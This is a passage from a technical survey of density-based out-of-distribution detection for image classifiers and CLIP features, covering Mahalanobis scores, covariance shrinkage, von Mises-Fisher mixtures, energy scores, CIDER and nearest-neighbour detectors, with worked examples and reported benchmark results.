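$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i-\mu_{y_i})(z_i-\mu_{y_i})^{\top}$$

The diagonal of this table holds the variance of each number in the feature around the class means. The other entries record which numbers vary together. A new feature $z$ then gets the score

$$S(z) = -\min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The expression after the minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $z$ is from a class mean relative to the usual spread in that direction.

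A two-dimensional example shows how Mahalanobis distance differs from Euclidean distance. Suppose the class mean is at the origin and $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4, 0.25)$, so the standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are therefore $4/4 = 1$ and $4/0.25 = 16$. The Gaussian density is $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800, times as high at the first point as at the second.

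As with round Gaussians of equal spread, this score ranks images in the same order as their highest class density, because all the classes share $\Sigma$.

Lee and colleagues argued in 2018 that the features of a trained network "might also follow" Gaussian distributions, one per class with a shared covariance, because Bayes' rule then gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form that the network's last layer computes. But softmax class probabilities do not imply Gaussian features. Multiplying out the squared distance in the Gaussian density produces a term $z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$ that is the same for every class and cancels from the class probabilities. Any other factor that depends on $z$ alone would cancel too, so features with quite different distributions can have identical class probabilities. A detector needs the part that cancels, because it records how far an image is from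 all the classes together.

The main evidence was therefore experimental. One test used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with images of house numbers from the SVHN collection as the OOD images. ODIN is an earlier method that processes a classifier's input and output.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
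| Mahalanobis, final features only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, with adjusted images | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis, with several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis, with both additions | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The plain score worked better than the class probability but worse than ODIN. Most of the improvement came from the two additions. One changes every pixel of the image slightly, in the direction that raises the score, and then scores the image again. The other fits separate Gaussians to the features at several depths of the network and takes a weighted sum of their scores, with weights learned from validation images. Later work has mostly used only the plain score on the final features.

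### How many images the covariance needs

The covariance matrix of 512-dimensional CLIP features has $512 \times 513/2 = 131{,}328$ distinct entries. Giving each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes its own matrix would mean estimating about 131 million entries, so the classes share one.

Even a shared covariance needs a minimum number of images before it can be inverted. The deviations from each class mean add up to zero, so $N$ images in $K$ classes vary around their means in at most $N-K$ independent directions. Sixteen photographs each of cats, foxes and deer give 45 directions out of 512. The estimated variance in the other 467 is zero, so the score would divide by zero. The forest camera would need at least 515 photographs for $\Sigma$ to have an inverse. ImageNet with 16 photographs per class easily meets this requirement, since 16,000 images in 1,000 classes make $N-K$ equal to 15,000.

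Barely exceeding this minimum is not enough, because an estimated covariance overstates the largest variances and understates the smallest. The score divides by these variances, so understating the smallest ones inflates the distances of new images. For the images used in the fit, the average squared distance to their own class mean is exactly 512, whatever the data. For new images from the same three classes, it would be about 680 if the features were perfectly Gaussian and the fit had used 2,048 images. A user who set the threshold on the fitted images would therefore reject far too many new ones.

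The standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a round one that has the same average variance $m$:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma + \lambda\, m I$$

In the two-dimensional example, $m$ is 2.125, and $\lambda = 0.5$ changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to 3.06 and 1.19. The squared distances of the two points change from 1 and 16 to 1.3 and 3.4. At $\lambda = 1$, the score ranks images by ordinary distance. With more photographs to estimate the shape from, the user can choose a smaller $\lambda$ and keep more of that shape.

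There are several rules for choosing $\lambda$. Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage uses a formula that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance, and a method called OAS aims for a lower error still. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-free CLIP-based Adaptation*, estimate the inverse directly, as

$$\widehat{\Sigma^{-1}} = D\left((N-1)\hat\Sigma + \mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)\, I\right)^{-1}$$

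where $D$ is the number of dimensions and the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances, $Dm$. Apart from an overall scale, which does not affect the ranking, this is shrinkage with $\lambda = D/(N-1+D)$. For the 48 forest photographs $\lambda$ is 92%, so almost nothing of the estimated shape survives. For 16,000 ImageNet photographs it is 3%. A shared covariance does nothing to steady the mean of a class with only a handful of images, which is a separate difficulty.

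Wang and colleagues used this estimate to classify images with CLIP features, adding the Gaussian classifier's outputs to those of the zero-shot classifier. The combined classifier averaged 76.05% accuracy over 11 datasets without gradient training, about the same as the 75.83% reported for methods that use it. This shows that the class means and shared covariance are good enough to distinguish the listed classes. The result is weak evidence that the density itself is accurate, because the term $z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$ cancels in their classifier too.

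### Subtracting a background Gaussian

A lynx is hard to detect partly because most variation between photographs is unrelated to species. The features of an ordinary cat photographed in odd light can be as far from the cat mean as those of a lynx in good light.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, deal with this by fitting one more Gaussian to all the ID images together, ignoring their labels. If $\mathrm{MD}_c(z)$ is the squared distance to class $c$ and $\mathrm{MD}_0(z)$ the squared distance under this background Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis score is

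$$S_{\text{rel}}(z) = -\min_c\,\big(\mathrm{MD}_c(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)\big)$$

Up to constants, this is a log likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the model of the nearest class fits the image than the model of all the ID data does.

In a two-dimensional example, the first dimension separates cats, at $-3$, from foxes, at $3$, and the second records the lighting. The variance within each class is 1 in both dimensions. With equal numbers of cats and foxes, the background Gaussian has a mean of zero, a variance of $1 + 3^2 = 10$ in the first dimension, and a variance of 1 in the second. A fox in odd light at $(3, 2.5)$ and an unlisted animal at $(0.5, 0)$ both have a squared distance of 6.25 to the fox mean, so their plain scores are equal. Subtracting the background distance gives $6.25 - (0.9 + 6.25) = -0.9$ for the fox and $6.25 - 0.025 \approx 6.2$ for the other animal. The lighting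 term cancels because lighting varies as much within each class as it does overall.

Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. They split the squared distance into contributions from separate directions, ordered by variance. OOD images were clearly farther away than ID images in the top 120 directions but not in the remaining ones, which made up much of the total. Subtracting the background distance reduced the contribution of these remaining directions to almost nothing and raised AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

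The gains were larger with CLIP features and no further training. AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.818 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and from 0.836 to 0.912 with CIFAR-10. But after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, a vision transformer reached 0.944 with the plain score and 0.931 with the relative one. CLIP without fine-tuning keeps a lot of the variation that the classes share. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of this variation, which leaves the background Gaussian little to correct.

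The subtraction can also remove evidence that an image is OOD. In the example, an image at $(3, 20)$ gets the same relative score as the fox in odd light, although it looks nothing like the ID data. The results in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which tested both scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers, are consistent with this. For one classifier, a SwinV2 network, the relative score cut FPR95 from 58.2% to 48.2% on NINCO, a near-OOD collection, but left it unchanged at 3.5% on iNaturalist plants. Averaged over all classifiers and five OOD collections, the two scores differed by less than one percentage point.

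Adjusting the class covariance can also improve detection. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that, in a near-OOD test with a small ResNet, the adjustment raised the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC from 0.688 to 0.798 and also improved the relative Mahalanobis score.

### The length of the feature

Müller and Hein investigated why the Mahalanobis score works very well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy, and traced much of the difference to the length of the feature vector before any scaling. In a Gaussian with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all features should have about the same length, because the squared length is a sum of many terms whose fluctuations mostly average out. The lengths of the SwinV2 network's features varied far more than that, both between and within classes.

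This makes detection worse because the score then depends partly on feature length. Images with short features got scores typical of ID images, whether they were ID or OOD. Very plain images, such as a single flat colour, tend to produce short features, so the detector accepted some of the least natural images in the tests as ID.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. The average FPR95 over the 44 networks fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three networks failed to improve. Two of those already had features of nearly constant length. Four of the 44 started from CLIP or SigLIP training and later became ImageNet classifiers:

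| Network | FPR95, original length | FPR95, length one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 28.2% | 22.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 27.1% | 22.0% |
| SigLIP, ViT-so400M | 28.8% | 24.5% |

A CLIP-based classifier had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 14 of 17 sets of synthetic images, such as noise and flat colours, before the change. Afterwards, its FPR95 was below 10% on all 17.

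CLIP's own encoder, without ImageNet training, may behave differently. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) fitted a single Gaussian to 2,500 images from one collection and used it to detect images from five others. With CLIP ViT-B/32, dividing each feature vector by its length lowered AUROC from 0.895 to 0.853 when the ID images were COCO's everyday scenes, and from 0.947 to 0.944 when they came from CIFAR-100. They argue that the division helps when the OOD images have unusual lengths that distort the comparison, and otherwise discards a little information. The test mostly concerns telling one kind of image collection from another, so it gives little evidence about detecting a lynx among cats, but it is a reason to try both versions on CLIP features.

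### Whether CLIP features are Gaussian

A Gaussian can rank images usefully without matching the true distribution, but its densities can be used as probabilities only if it is close to that distribution.

Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, claim that it is close. They fit one mean $\mu$ and one covariance $\Sigma$ to the features of a broad image collection, and compute

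$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu), \qquad \log p(w) = -\tfrac12 \lVert w\rVert^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This step, called whitening, gives every coordinate a variance of one and removes the correlations. It would move the points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ from the earlier example to $(1,0)$ and $(0,4)$.

The squared length of $w$ is a Mahalanobis distance that does not use classes, like the background term that Ren and colleagues subtract. It therefore measures how unusual an image is among images in general. A sharp daylight photograph of a lynx should look ordinary even if lynx is not a listed class, so the method is better suited to detecting covariate shift than unlisted classes. In tests by Betser and colleagues, artistic versions of ImageNet classes had larger norms than the ImageNet photographs, and sketches and video-game images had larger norms than graffiti.

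The evidence for the Gaussian model came from normality tests on 5,000 COCO images, split into groups of 250. Over 98% of the whitened image coordinates passed. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026) gives a theoretical reason by deriving Gaussian features from the type of contrastive loss that CLIP uses. According to *Shared Gaussianization* (2026), that result applies to low-dimensional projections of the features and relies on assumptions about how well pairs align and how tightly the features concentrate.

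Ahnouch and Elaachak object that single coordinates or low-dimensional projections don't show how all 768 coordinates of a CLIP ViT-L/14 feature are jointly distributed. Suppose we multiplied the whitened features of half the images by 0.85 and those of the other half by 1.15. Each coordinate would still be close to Gaussian. But because the multiplier scales all the coordinates of a feature together, the feature lengths would cluster around 23.5 and 31.9, whereas under a true Gaussian nearly all of them would be close to 27.7.

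CLIP's features seem to behave similarly. Ahnouch and Elaachak closely reproduced the published image results and found that the whitened length had a standard deviation of 3.92, compared with 0.65 for Gaussian data processed the same way. The normality tests had not detected this because the groups were small. When all 5,000 images were tested as one group, only 26.4% of coordinates passed, compared with 96.4% for Gaussian data. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, published in 2024, had already called the normal distribution "a crude approximation" for whitened CLIP.

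They also point out that the contrastive loss, which ignores length, cannot by itself give the lengths a Gaussian distribution.

The effect on ranking is mild. Across six encoders, the whitened length had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the distance to an image's nearest neighbours, which assumes no particular distribution. For CLIP ViT-B/32, it also detected images from other collections better than the neighbour distance, with an AUROC of 0.895 against 0.688 when COCO was the ID data. But a threshold set by the Gaussian formula to reject 1% of ordinary images would reject 31.2% of them. Estimating the one-dimensional distribution of lengths from data reduced this to 1.0%. Gaussian scores on CLIP features are therefore probably reliable for ranking images, but their values should not be read as probabilities.

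Ahnouch and Elaachak's results also seem to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that the useful signal lies in the directions of high variance. For CLIP with COCO as the ID data, the low-variance directions alone gave an AUROC of 0.896, while the high-variance directions alone gave 0.414, which is worse than chance. The most likely explanation is that the two tests differ. Images from another collection can differ from COCO in directions in which COCO images hardly vary, while an unlisted animal differs from the listed ones along the same directions that separate the listed ones from each other. If that is right, no single weighting of the directions is best for both tests.

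### Which layer to use

An encoder processes an image in a sequence of layers, and any layer can supply the feature. Lee and colleagues found in 2018 that a classifier's earlier layers often gave better Mahalanobis scores than its last layer.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2025) studied the question in seven kinds of vision model, including CLIP. For CLIP, it used the final projection to map each layer's feature into the space shared with text and then computed an MCM score, so it did not test Gaussians. The last layer was usually the best single choice, but averaging the scores of several layers still helped because CLIP's layers carry fairly different information while mostly agreeing on the class. With ImageNet as the ID data and CLIP-B/16 as the model, averaging lowered FPR95 on the usual four OOD datasets from 42.3% to 30.7%, which is still worse than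 the 25.4% that NegLabel reached with mined words.

Individual results varied widely around the average. FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on Textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a dataset of scenes. The best combinations of layers differed between ID datasets, and the newer SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder models did not benefit as reliably as CLIP.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose layers without using OOD images. They try many combinations and keep the one whose scores on unlabelled ID images have the lowest entropy, meaning the scores are the most tightly clustered. Low entropy is a rough guide, because a score that gave every image the same value would have the lowest possible entropy and detect nothing.

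Gaussians might get more out of the middle layers than MCM does, because they don't need a projection trained for the last layer. *LE-GDA* (2026) fits a separate Gaussian classifier at each CLIP layer, and describes earlier training-free, few-shot methods for adapting CLIP as limited to the final feature. *LE-GDA* is a classification method, so whether the same Gaussians would help detect unlisted classes remains open.

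### Objections to density as a test of novelty

Flagging low-density inputs as novel can fail badly when the density model is trained on raw pixels. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) examined networks that learn a density over whole images. After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, these networks gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN, so a detector based on them would have rated the SVHN images as more typical than the CIFAR-10 ones. The paper also shows mathematically that a restricted version of one such network, Glow, would fail in this way whatever parameter values it learned. The models seemed to capture low-level pixel statistics more than what the images showed.

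Part of the problem is that typical data in many dimensions can lie far from the point of highest density. A 512-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of one in every direction is densest at its centre, but a typical sample lies at a squared distance of about 512 from the centre, where the density is about $e^{256}$ times lower. A bland image with features near the centre could therefore score better than any real image.

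On the same pair of collections, a Gaussian fitted to a classifier's features gave an AUROC of 0.939 in the 2018 tests, even without the additions. Training on class labels had evidently made the features reflect the images' content. Modelling features instead of pixels therefore answers much of this objection in practice, but it doesn't remove the mechanism. Müller and Hein's detectors accepted flat-colour images, which is a similar failure in feature space.

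*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes a more basic objection, which holds even when the density is exactly right. Whether an image is an anomaly should not depend on how a computer encodes it, but its density does. If an invertible function $f$ recodes a single number $x$ as $y = f(x)$, the density becomes

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Whether a point has low density depends on the coordinates used. A standard Gaussian has density 0.40 at $x = 0$ and 0.05 at $x = 2$. If each $x$ is replaced by the share of the distribution below it, no information is lost, but the density becomes 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so a detector that looks for low density flags nothing. Other recodings can reverse which points have the higher density. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) constructs a case with two overlapping Gaussians in which a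 change of variables makes a density threshold fail.

Invertible linear changes of coordinates do not affect Mahalanobis distances, because the means and covariance change together. Non-linear changes do affect them. For example, dividing features by their length, which also discards information, changed FPR95 by 15 percentage points for one of the CLIP-based classifiers. The choice of features is therefore an assumption about which differences matter, and it cannot be justified from the density.

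A likelihood ratio does better because the factor $|f'(x)|$ appears in both densities and cancels. This favours the relative Mahalanobis score in principle, though with fitted Gaussians the cancellation is exact only when $f$ is linear. A likelihood ratio also requires the user to choose a background distribution, which in NegLabel means picking a vocabulary.

There are also limits on what any detector can learn from ID examples. Any region of feature space that a detector accepts could also contain some kind of unknown image. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the theory of learning from finite samples to prove that in several settings no algorithm can learn to detect OOD data. They add that some of their theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution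 (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case rather than requiring a single bound for all cases.

Good features make the favourable cases more common because they tend to place different animals in different regions, but an untested animal may still fall in the same region as another.

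## Distributions on the unit sphere and nearest neighbours

A Gaussian assigns probability to vectors of every length, but CLIP compares features that all have length one. The von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution is defined only on vectors of that length. It has far fewer parameters than a Gaussian with a full covariance, and it is closely related to the softmax that CLIP uses to classify images.

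### The von Mises-Fisher distribution

For a unit vector $z$ in $d$ dimensions, the vMF density is

$$p(z) = C_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\,\mu^{\top} z}$$

where the unit vector $\mu$ is the centre and $\kappa \ge 0$ is the concentration. The density depends only on the cosine $\mu^{\top}z$. The constant $C_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability equal to one. It is the same for every $\mu$, because moving the centre only rotates the distribution.

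At $\kappa = 0$ the distribution is uniform over the sphere, and as $\kappa$ grows it concentrates around the centre $\mu$. Since $\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\mu^{\top}z$ for unit vectors, the density is also proportional to $e^{-\kappa\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2/2}$, which is an isotropic Gaussian with variance $1/\kappa$, restricted to the sphere. Its spread is the same in every direction around $\mu$, so it cannot describe a class that stretches further in one direction than in another.

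Whether a given $\kappa$ is high depends on the number of dimensions. In 512 dimensions, almost all of the sphere lies at nearly a right angle to any centre, so even with $\kappa = 100$ the average cosine with the centre is only about 0.19. An average cosine of 0.8 requires a $\kappa$ of about 1,100.

To fit the distribution to a class, the user averages the features of its images. The direction of the average is the estimate of $\mu$, and its length $\bar r$ gives the concentration through a standard approximation:

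$$\kappa \approx \frac{\bar r\,(d-\bar r^2)}{1-\bar r^2}$$

When unit-length features point in nearly the same direction, the length of their average, $\bar r$, is close to 1, so $\kappa$ is large.

### The mixture behind the softmax

Suppose each of $K$ equally common classes has a vMF distribution with its own centre $\mu_c$ and the same $\kappa$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $c$ as

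$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\tfrac1K\, C_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\mu_c^{\top}z}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\tfrac1K\, C_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\mu_j^{\top}z}} = \frac{e^{\mu_c^{\top}z/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\mu_j^{\top}z/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = \frac1\kappa$$

With the features of the class names as centres, this is CLIP's classifier. Its final temperature of 0.01 corresponds to a concentration of 100.

The same assumptions give the density of an image's feature over all the classes together:

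$$\log p(z) = \log\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{\kappa\mu_c^{\top}z} + \log C_d(\kappa) - \log K$$

The last two terms are the same for every image, so a detector can rank images by the sum alone.

The ranking depends on $\kappa$. Suppose a photograph of a cat has cosines of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 with the centres for cat, fox and deer, while a photograph of an unlisted animal has a cosine of 0.28 with all three. At $\kappa = 100$ the logarithms of the sums are 30.0 for the cat and 29.1 for the unlisted animal, so the cat looks more familiar. At $\kappa = 10$ they are 3.2 and 3.9, so the order reverses. The three distributions are now so wide that they overlap, which makes the density high between the classes.

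As with Gaussian features, the softmax does not imply that the features follow this distribution, so a temperature that works well for classification may not match the actual spread of the classes.

In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained a network through the vMF model with $\tau = 0.1$, or $\kappa = 10$, in 128 dimensions. A vMF distribution with this $\kappa$ would put a typical feature about 86° from its class centre, but the average on CIFAR-10 was about 21°. Anyone using the density itself should therefore estimate $\kappa$ from the features instead of setting it to $1/\tau$.

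### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, arrived at the same sum from ordinary classifiers. Such a classifier computes one number $f_i(x)$ per class, called a logit, and passes the logits through a softmax. The energy of an image is

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

and the detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score. If the logits are the cosines $\mu_i^{\top}z$ and $T = 1/\kappa$, the score ranks images exactly as the vMF mixture does.

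The term comes from physics, where lower energy means higher probability: $p(x) = e^{-E(x)/T}/Z$. The constant $Z$ makes the total probability one. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes, $Z$ is the same for every sample, so a detector can ignore it. For the vMF mixture, $Z$ is $K/C_d(\kappa)$. If features could have unlimited length, the sum would have an infinite integral, so no constant could turn it into a density.

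Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training images. But adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing the training loss, so the loss does not fully determine the energy. As with the Gaussian models, the support for the score is mainly experimental.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number had similar top class probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the energy score lowered average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 and fell on two of the datasets, so much of the benefit was at the threshold FPR95 uses.

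The energy score did worse than MCM on CLIP without fine-tuning, but training on images can change this. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder together with an ordinary classification layer on ImageNet. The energy score then had an AUROC of 0.865 on the near-OOD part of OpenOOD v1.5, compared with 0.742 for NegLabel on CLIP without fine-tuning. NegLabel still did better on the far-OOD part, with 0.943 against 0.920.

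### Shaping the features with CIDER

The detectors described so far use an encoder's features as they are. Ming and colleagues' CIDER instead trains a network with two losses so that its features more closely follow a well-separated vMF mixture.

The compactness loss is the average of $-\log p(y_i \mid z_i)$ over the training images, where $y_i$ is the correct class and the probability comes from the vMF formula. It rewards a feature for lying closer to its own class centre than to the others. The dispersion loss pushes the centres themselves apart:

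$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\left(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} e^{\mu_i^{\top}\mu_j/\tau}\right)$$

CIDER minimises the dispersion loss plus twice the compactness loss. The exponential in the dispersion loss gives the most weight to the nearest pairs of class centres. For each image it processes, CIDER moves the centre of the image's class slightly towards the image's feature, then rescales the centre to length one.

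Dispersion helps because features of unlisted classes often lie between those of the listed ones. If a detector accepts cats and dogs, a fox's features will probably lie between theirs, and the fox is easier to detect when that gap is wider. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average angle between class centres was 87.5° with CIDER and 75.5° with supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together without stating a distribution for them. The largest possible average for ten centres is about 96°. The average angle between features and their own class centre was nearly the same for both methods, at 21.4° with CIDER and 22.1° with supervised contrastive training.

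The main test used a ResNet-34 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. CIDER had an average FPR95 of 46.9% over five OOD collections, compared with 60.2% for supervised contrastive training using the same nearest-neighbour score. The difference in AUROC was smaller, with 0.877 for CIDER and 0.861 for supervised contrastive training.

The gain from dispersion was uneven:

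| Training loss | LSUN | Places365 | Average AUROC, five collections | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compactness only | 0.858 | 0.796 | 0.857 | 75.2% |
| Dispersion only | 0.698 | 0.548 | 0.541 | 2.0% |
| Both | 0.963 | 0.734 | 0.877 | 75.4% |

Dispersion alone fails because it doesn't tie an image to its centre. Adding it to compactness greatly improved detection on LSUN but worsened it on Places365, although both datasets consist of scenes. Wider spacing between classes evidently doesn't guarantee that a particular kind of unknown image will fall between them.

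Ming and colleagues train CIDER with an explicit distribution, but by default they score new images by their distance to stored training features rather than by using that distribution.

### Detection by the k-th nearest neighbour

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) stores the feature of every ID training image, scaled to length one. The score for a new image with feature $z$ is $-r_k(z)$, where $r_k(z)$ is the distance to the $k$-th closest stored feature. The detector does not need class labels, although the network that supplies the features was usually trained with them.

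This distance is a density estimate in disguise. A ball around $z$ that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour contains $k$ of the $n$ stored features, or a share $k/n$ of the distribution. Dividing that share by the ball's volume $V_k(z)$ gives

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\,V_k(z)}$$

On a flat plane, for example, suppose the detector has stored 1,000 features and the tenth-closest is 0.1 away. The estimated density is $10/(1000 \times \pi \times 0.01)$, or 0.32. If the tenth-closest were 0.2 away, the circle would have four times the area and the density would be 0.08.

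The surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions has $d-1$ dimensions of its own, so the volume of a small ball on it is roughly proportional to $r_k^{\,d-1}$. Hence

$$\log\hat p(z) = -(d-1)\log r_k(z) + \text{constant}$$

and ranking by distance is the same as ranking by estimated density. The density values themselves are unusable. In 512 dimensions, a distance 10% greater lowers the estimate by a factor of about $10^{21}$.

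Sun and colleagues describe the method as free of distributional assumptions, which is true in that it doesn't prescribe a shape for the ID features. But it does assume that the density is fairly even inside the ball, that the stored images are typical of future ID images, and that distance in feature space reflects the differences that matter. Their proof that the detector makes the best possible decision given the estimated density also assumes that OOD features are spread evenly over the region where ID density is low. That last assumption is likely to fail for a forest camera, because unlisted animals resemble listed ones.

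On ImageNet, measuring distance without first scaling the features to length one raised FPR95 by 61 percentage points, to nearly 100%. ID images tended to have longer features than OOD images, so two ID features could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

A small $k$ makes the score sensitive to individual stored images, while a large $k$ averages over a region that may extend into other classes. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose $k$ values of 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best $k$ depends on how many images the detector stores. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features, it fell from 1,000 to 10.

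Storing features for only 1% of the training images reduced accuracy very little. With contrastively trained features, FPR95 rose from 38.5% to 39.2%, while the time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for a plain softmax score. Memory use falls by a larger factor, from about 10.5 gigabytes for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, at 2,048 four-byte numbers each, to about 105 megabytes. However, a random 1% of a class with 50 photographs would probably contain one photograph or none.

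### Class centres in vision-language models

A vision-language model can supply class centres from text, images or both. Several methods use images to correct the weaknesses of text centres without storing every training feature.

*TagOOD* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is designed to remove the background from image features before computing class centres. A photograph labelled "orangutan" may also contain bamboo and dry grass, which could appear in OOD images too. TagOOD runs each photograph through RAM, a model that lists the objects in an image and produces an attention map for each one. It keeps only the parts of the image feature where the attention for an accepted object exceeds 0.5. A small network then maps these parts to a 512-dimensional feature. Training pulls each feature towards a moving class centre and also teaches the network to classify. The score of a new image is its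 highest cosine similarity to any class centre. If RAM finds no accepted object, the detector flags the image immediately.

With ImageNet as the ID data, TagOOD had an average FPR95 of 27.9% and an AUROC of 0.924 on the usual four OOD collections. Most of the improvement came from training the small network:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAM's confidence in its tags | 0.856 | 43.4% |
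| Cosine with the average object feature of a class | 0.833 | 39.9% |
| The same, after training the small network to classify | 0.916 | 32.1% |
| Full TagOOD, with the pull towards centres | 0.924 | 27.9% |

TagOOD's result is useful, but it required training on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and having people check which of RAM's tags matched the ImageNet classes. NegLabel reached an FPR95 of 25.4% on the same collections without any training photographs, though with a different encoder. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool classifiers, TagOOD accepted 51.9% of OOD images, while the best competing method in Li and colleagues' comparison accepted 34.5%.

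SUPREME keeps the text centres and adds image centres. It builds on an experiment by Wang, Riddell and colleagues in *Mitigating the Modality Gap*. They averaged the CLIP features of each class's photographs, computed one MCM score with these image centres and another with the class names, and took the mean of the two. On 100 ImageNet classes, this reduced FPR95 from 32.6% to 24.2% and raised AUROC from 0.945 to 0.958 without any training. Because of the modality gap, an OOD image can lie fairly close to the words "red fox", but it is less likely to lie close to the photographs of foxes as well.

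The full method learns from 16 photographs per class and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It learns a linear map from image features to text features and another in the opposite direction. It also learns its prompts as vectors and shifts them by a sample from a Gaussian fitted to the image features. SUPREME uses this Gaussian to prevent overfitting, not to score images by density. The final score is the mean of four MCM scores, which compare the original image feature and its mapped version with each kind of centre.

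On the full ImageNet test, SUPREME had an FPR95 of 20.7% and an AUROC of 0.954. FPR95 rose to 24.6% without the Gaussian, and to 26.0% with the ordinary MCM score in place of the four-part one. Computing the image centres from all the training photographs instead of 16 per class lowered FPR95 only from 20.7% to 20.3%, so a few typical photographs seem to be enough for balanced classes like these.

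Kim and Hwang change both encoders instead. They observe that fine-tuning CLIP with its original loss leaves images and texts in separate regions, and they add a term that draws the ID images and texts together. For an image feature $x_i$ with matching text feature $y_i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss becomes

$$-\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\tau} + (1-\lambda)\log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}$$

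with a matching loss for texts. At $\lambda = 0$ this is CLIP's own loss. The logarithm is the log density of a vMF mixture centred on the batch's texts, up to a constant, so a positive $\lambda$ rewards the encoder for giving ID images a high density. On its own, that reward would be highest if every image and text landed on the same point. The rest of the loss prevents this, and Kim and Hwang tried values of $\lambda$ no higher than 0.1.

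They combined the fine-tuned encoders with NegLabel's score, without its grouping step. The table gives their results with CLIP-B/16 and ImageNet:

| Encoders | FPR95, usual four collections | FPR95, near-OOD | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained CLIP | 28.0% | 75.9% | 66.6% |
| Fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 26.4% | 63.7% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the added term | 19.9% | 56.3% | 82.6% |

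The added term lowered FPR95 only when combined with negative labels. With MCM's score, the term raised FPR95 on the usual collections from 38.4% to 39.2%, although AUROC improved slightly, from 0.904 to 0.914. Kim and Hwang attribute the benefit to a clearer separation between accepted names and negative labels once the accepted names lie near the matching images. This explanation fits the FPR95 figures, since MCM never compares an image with a negative label.

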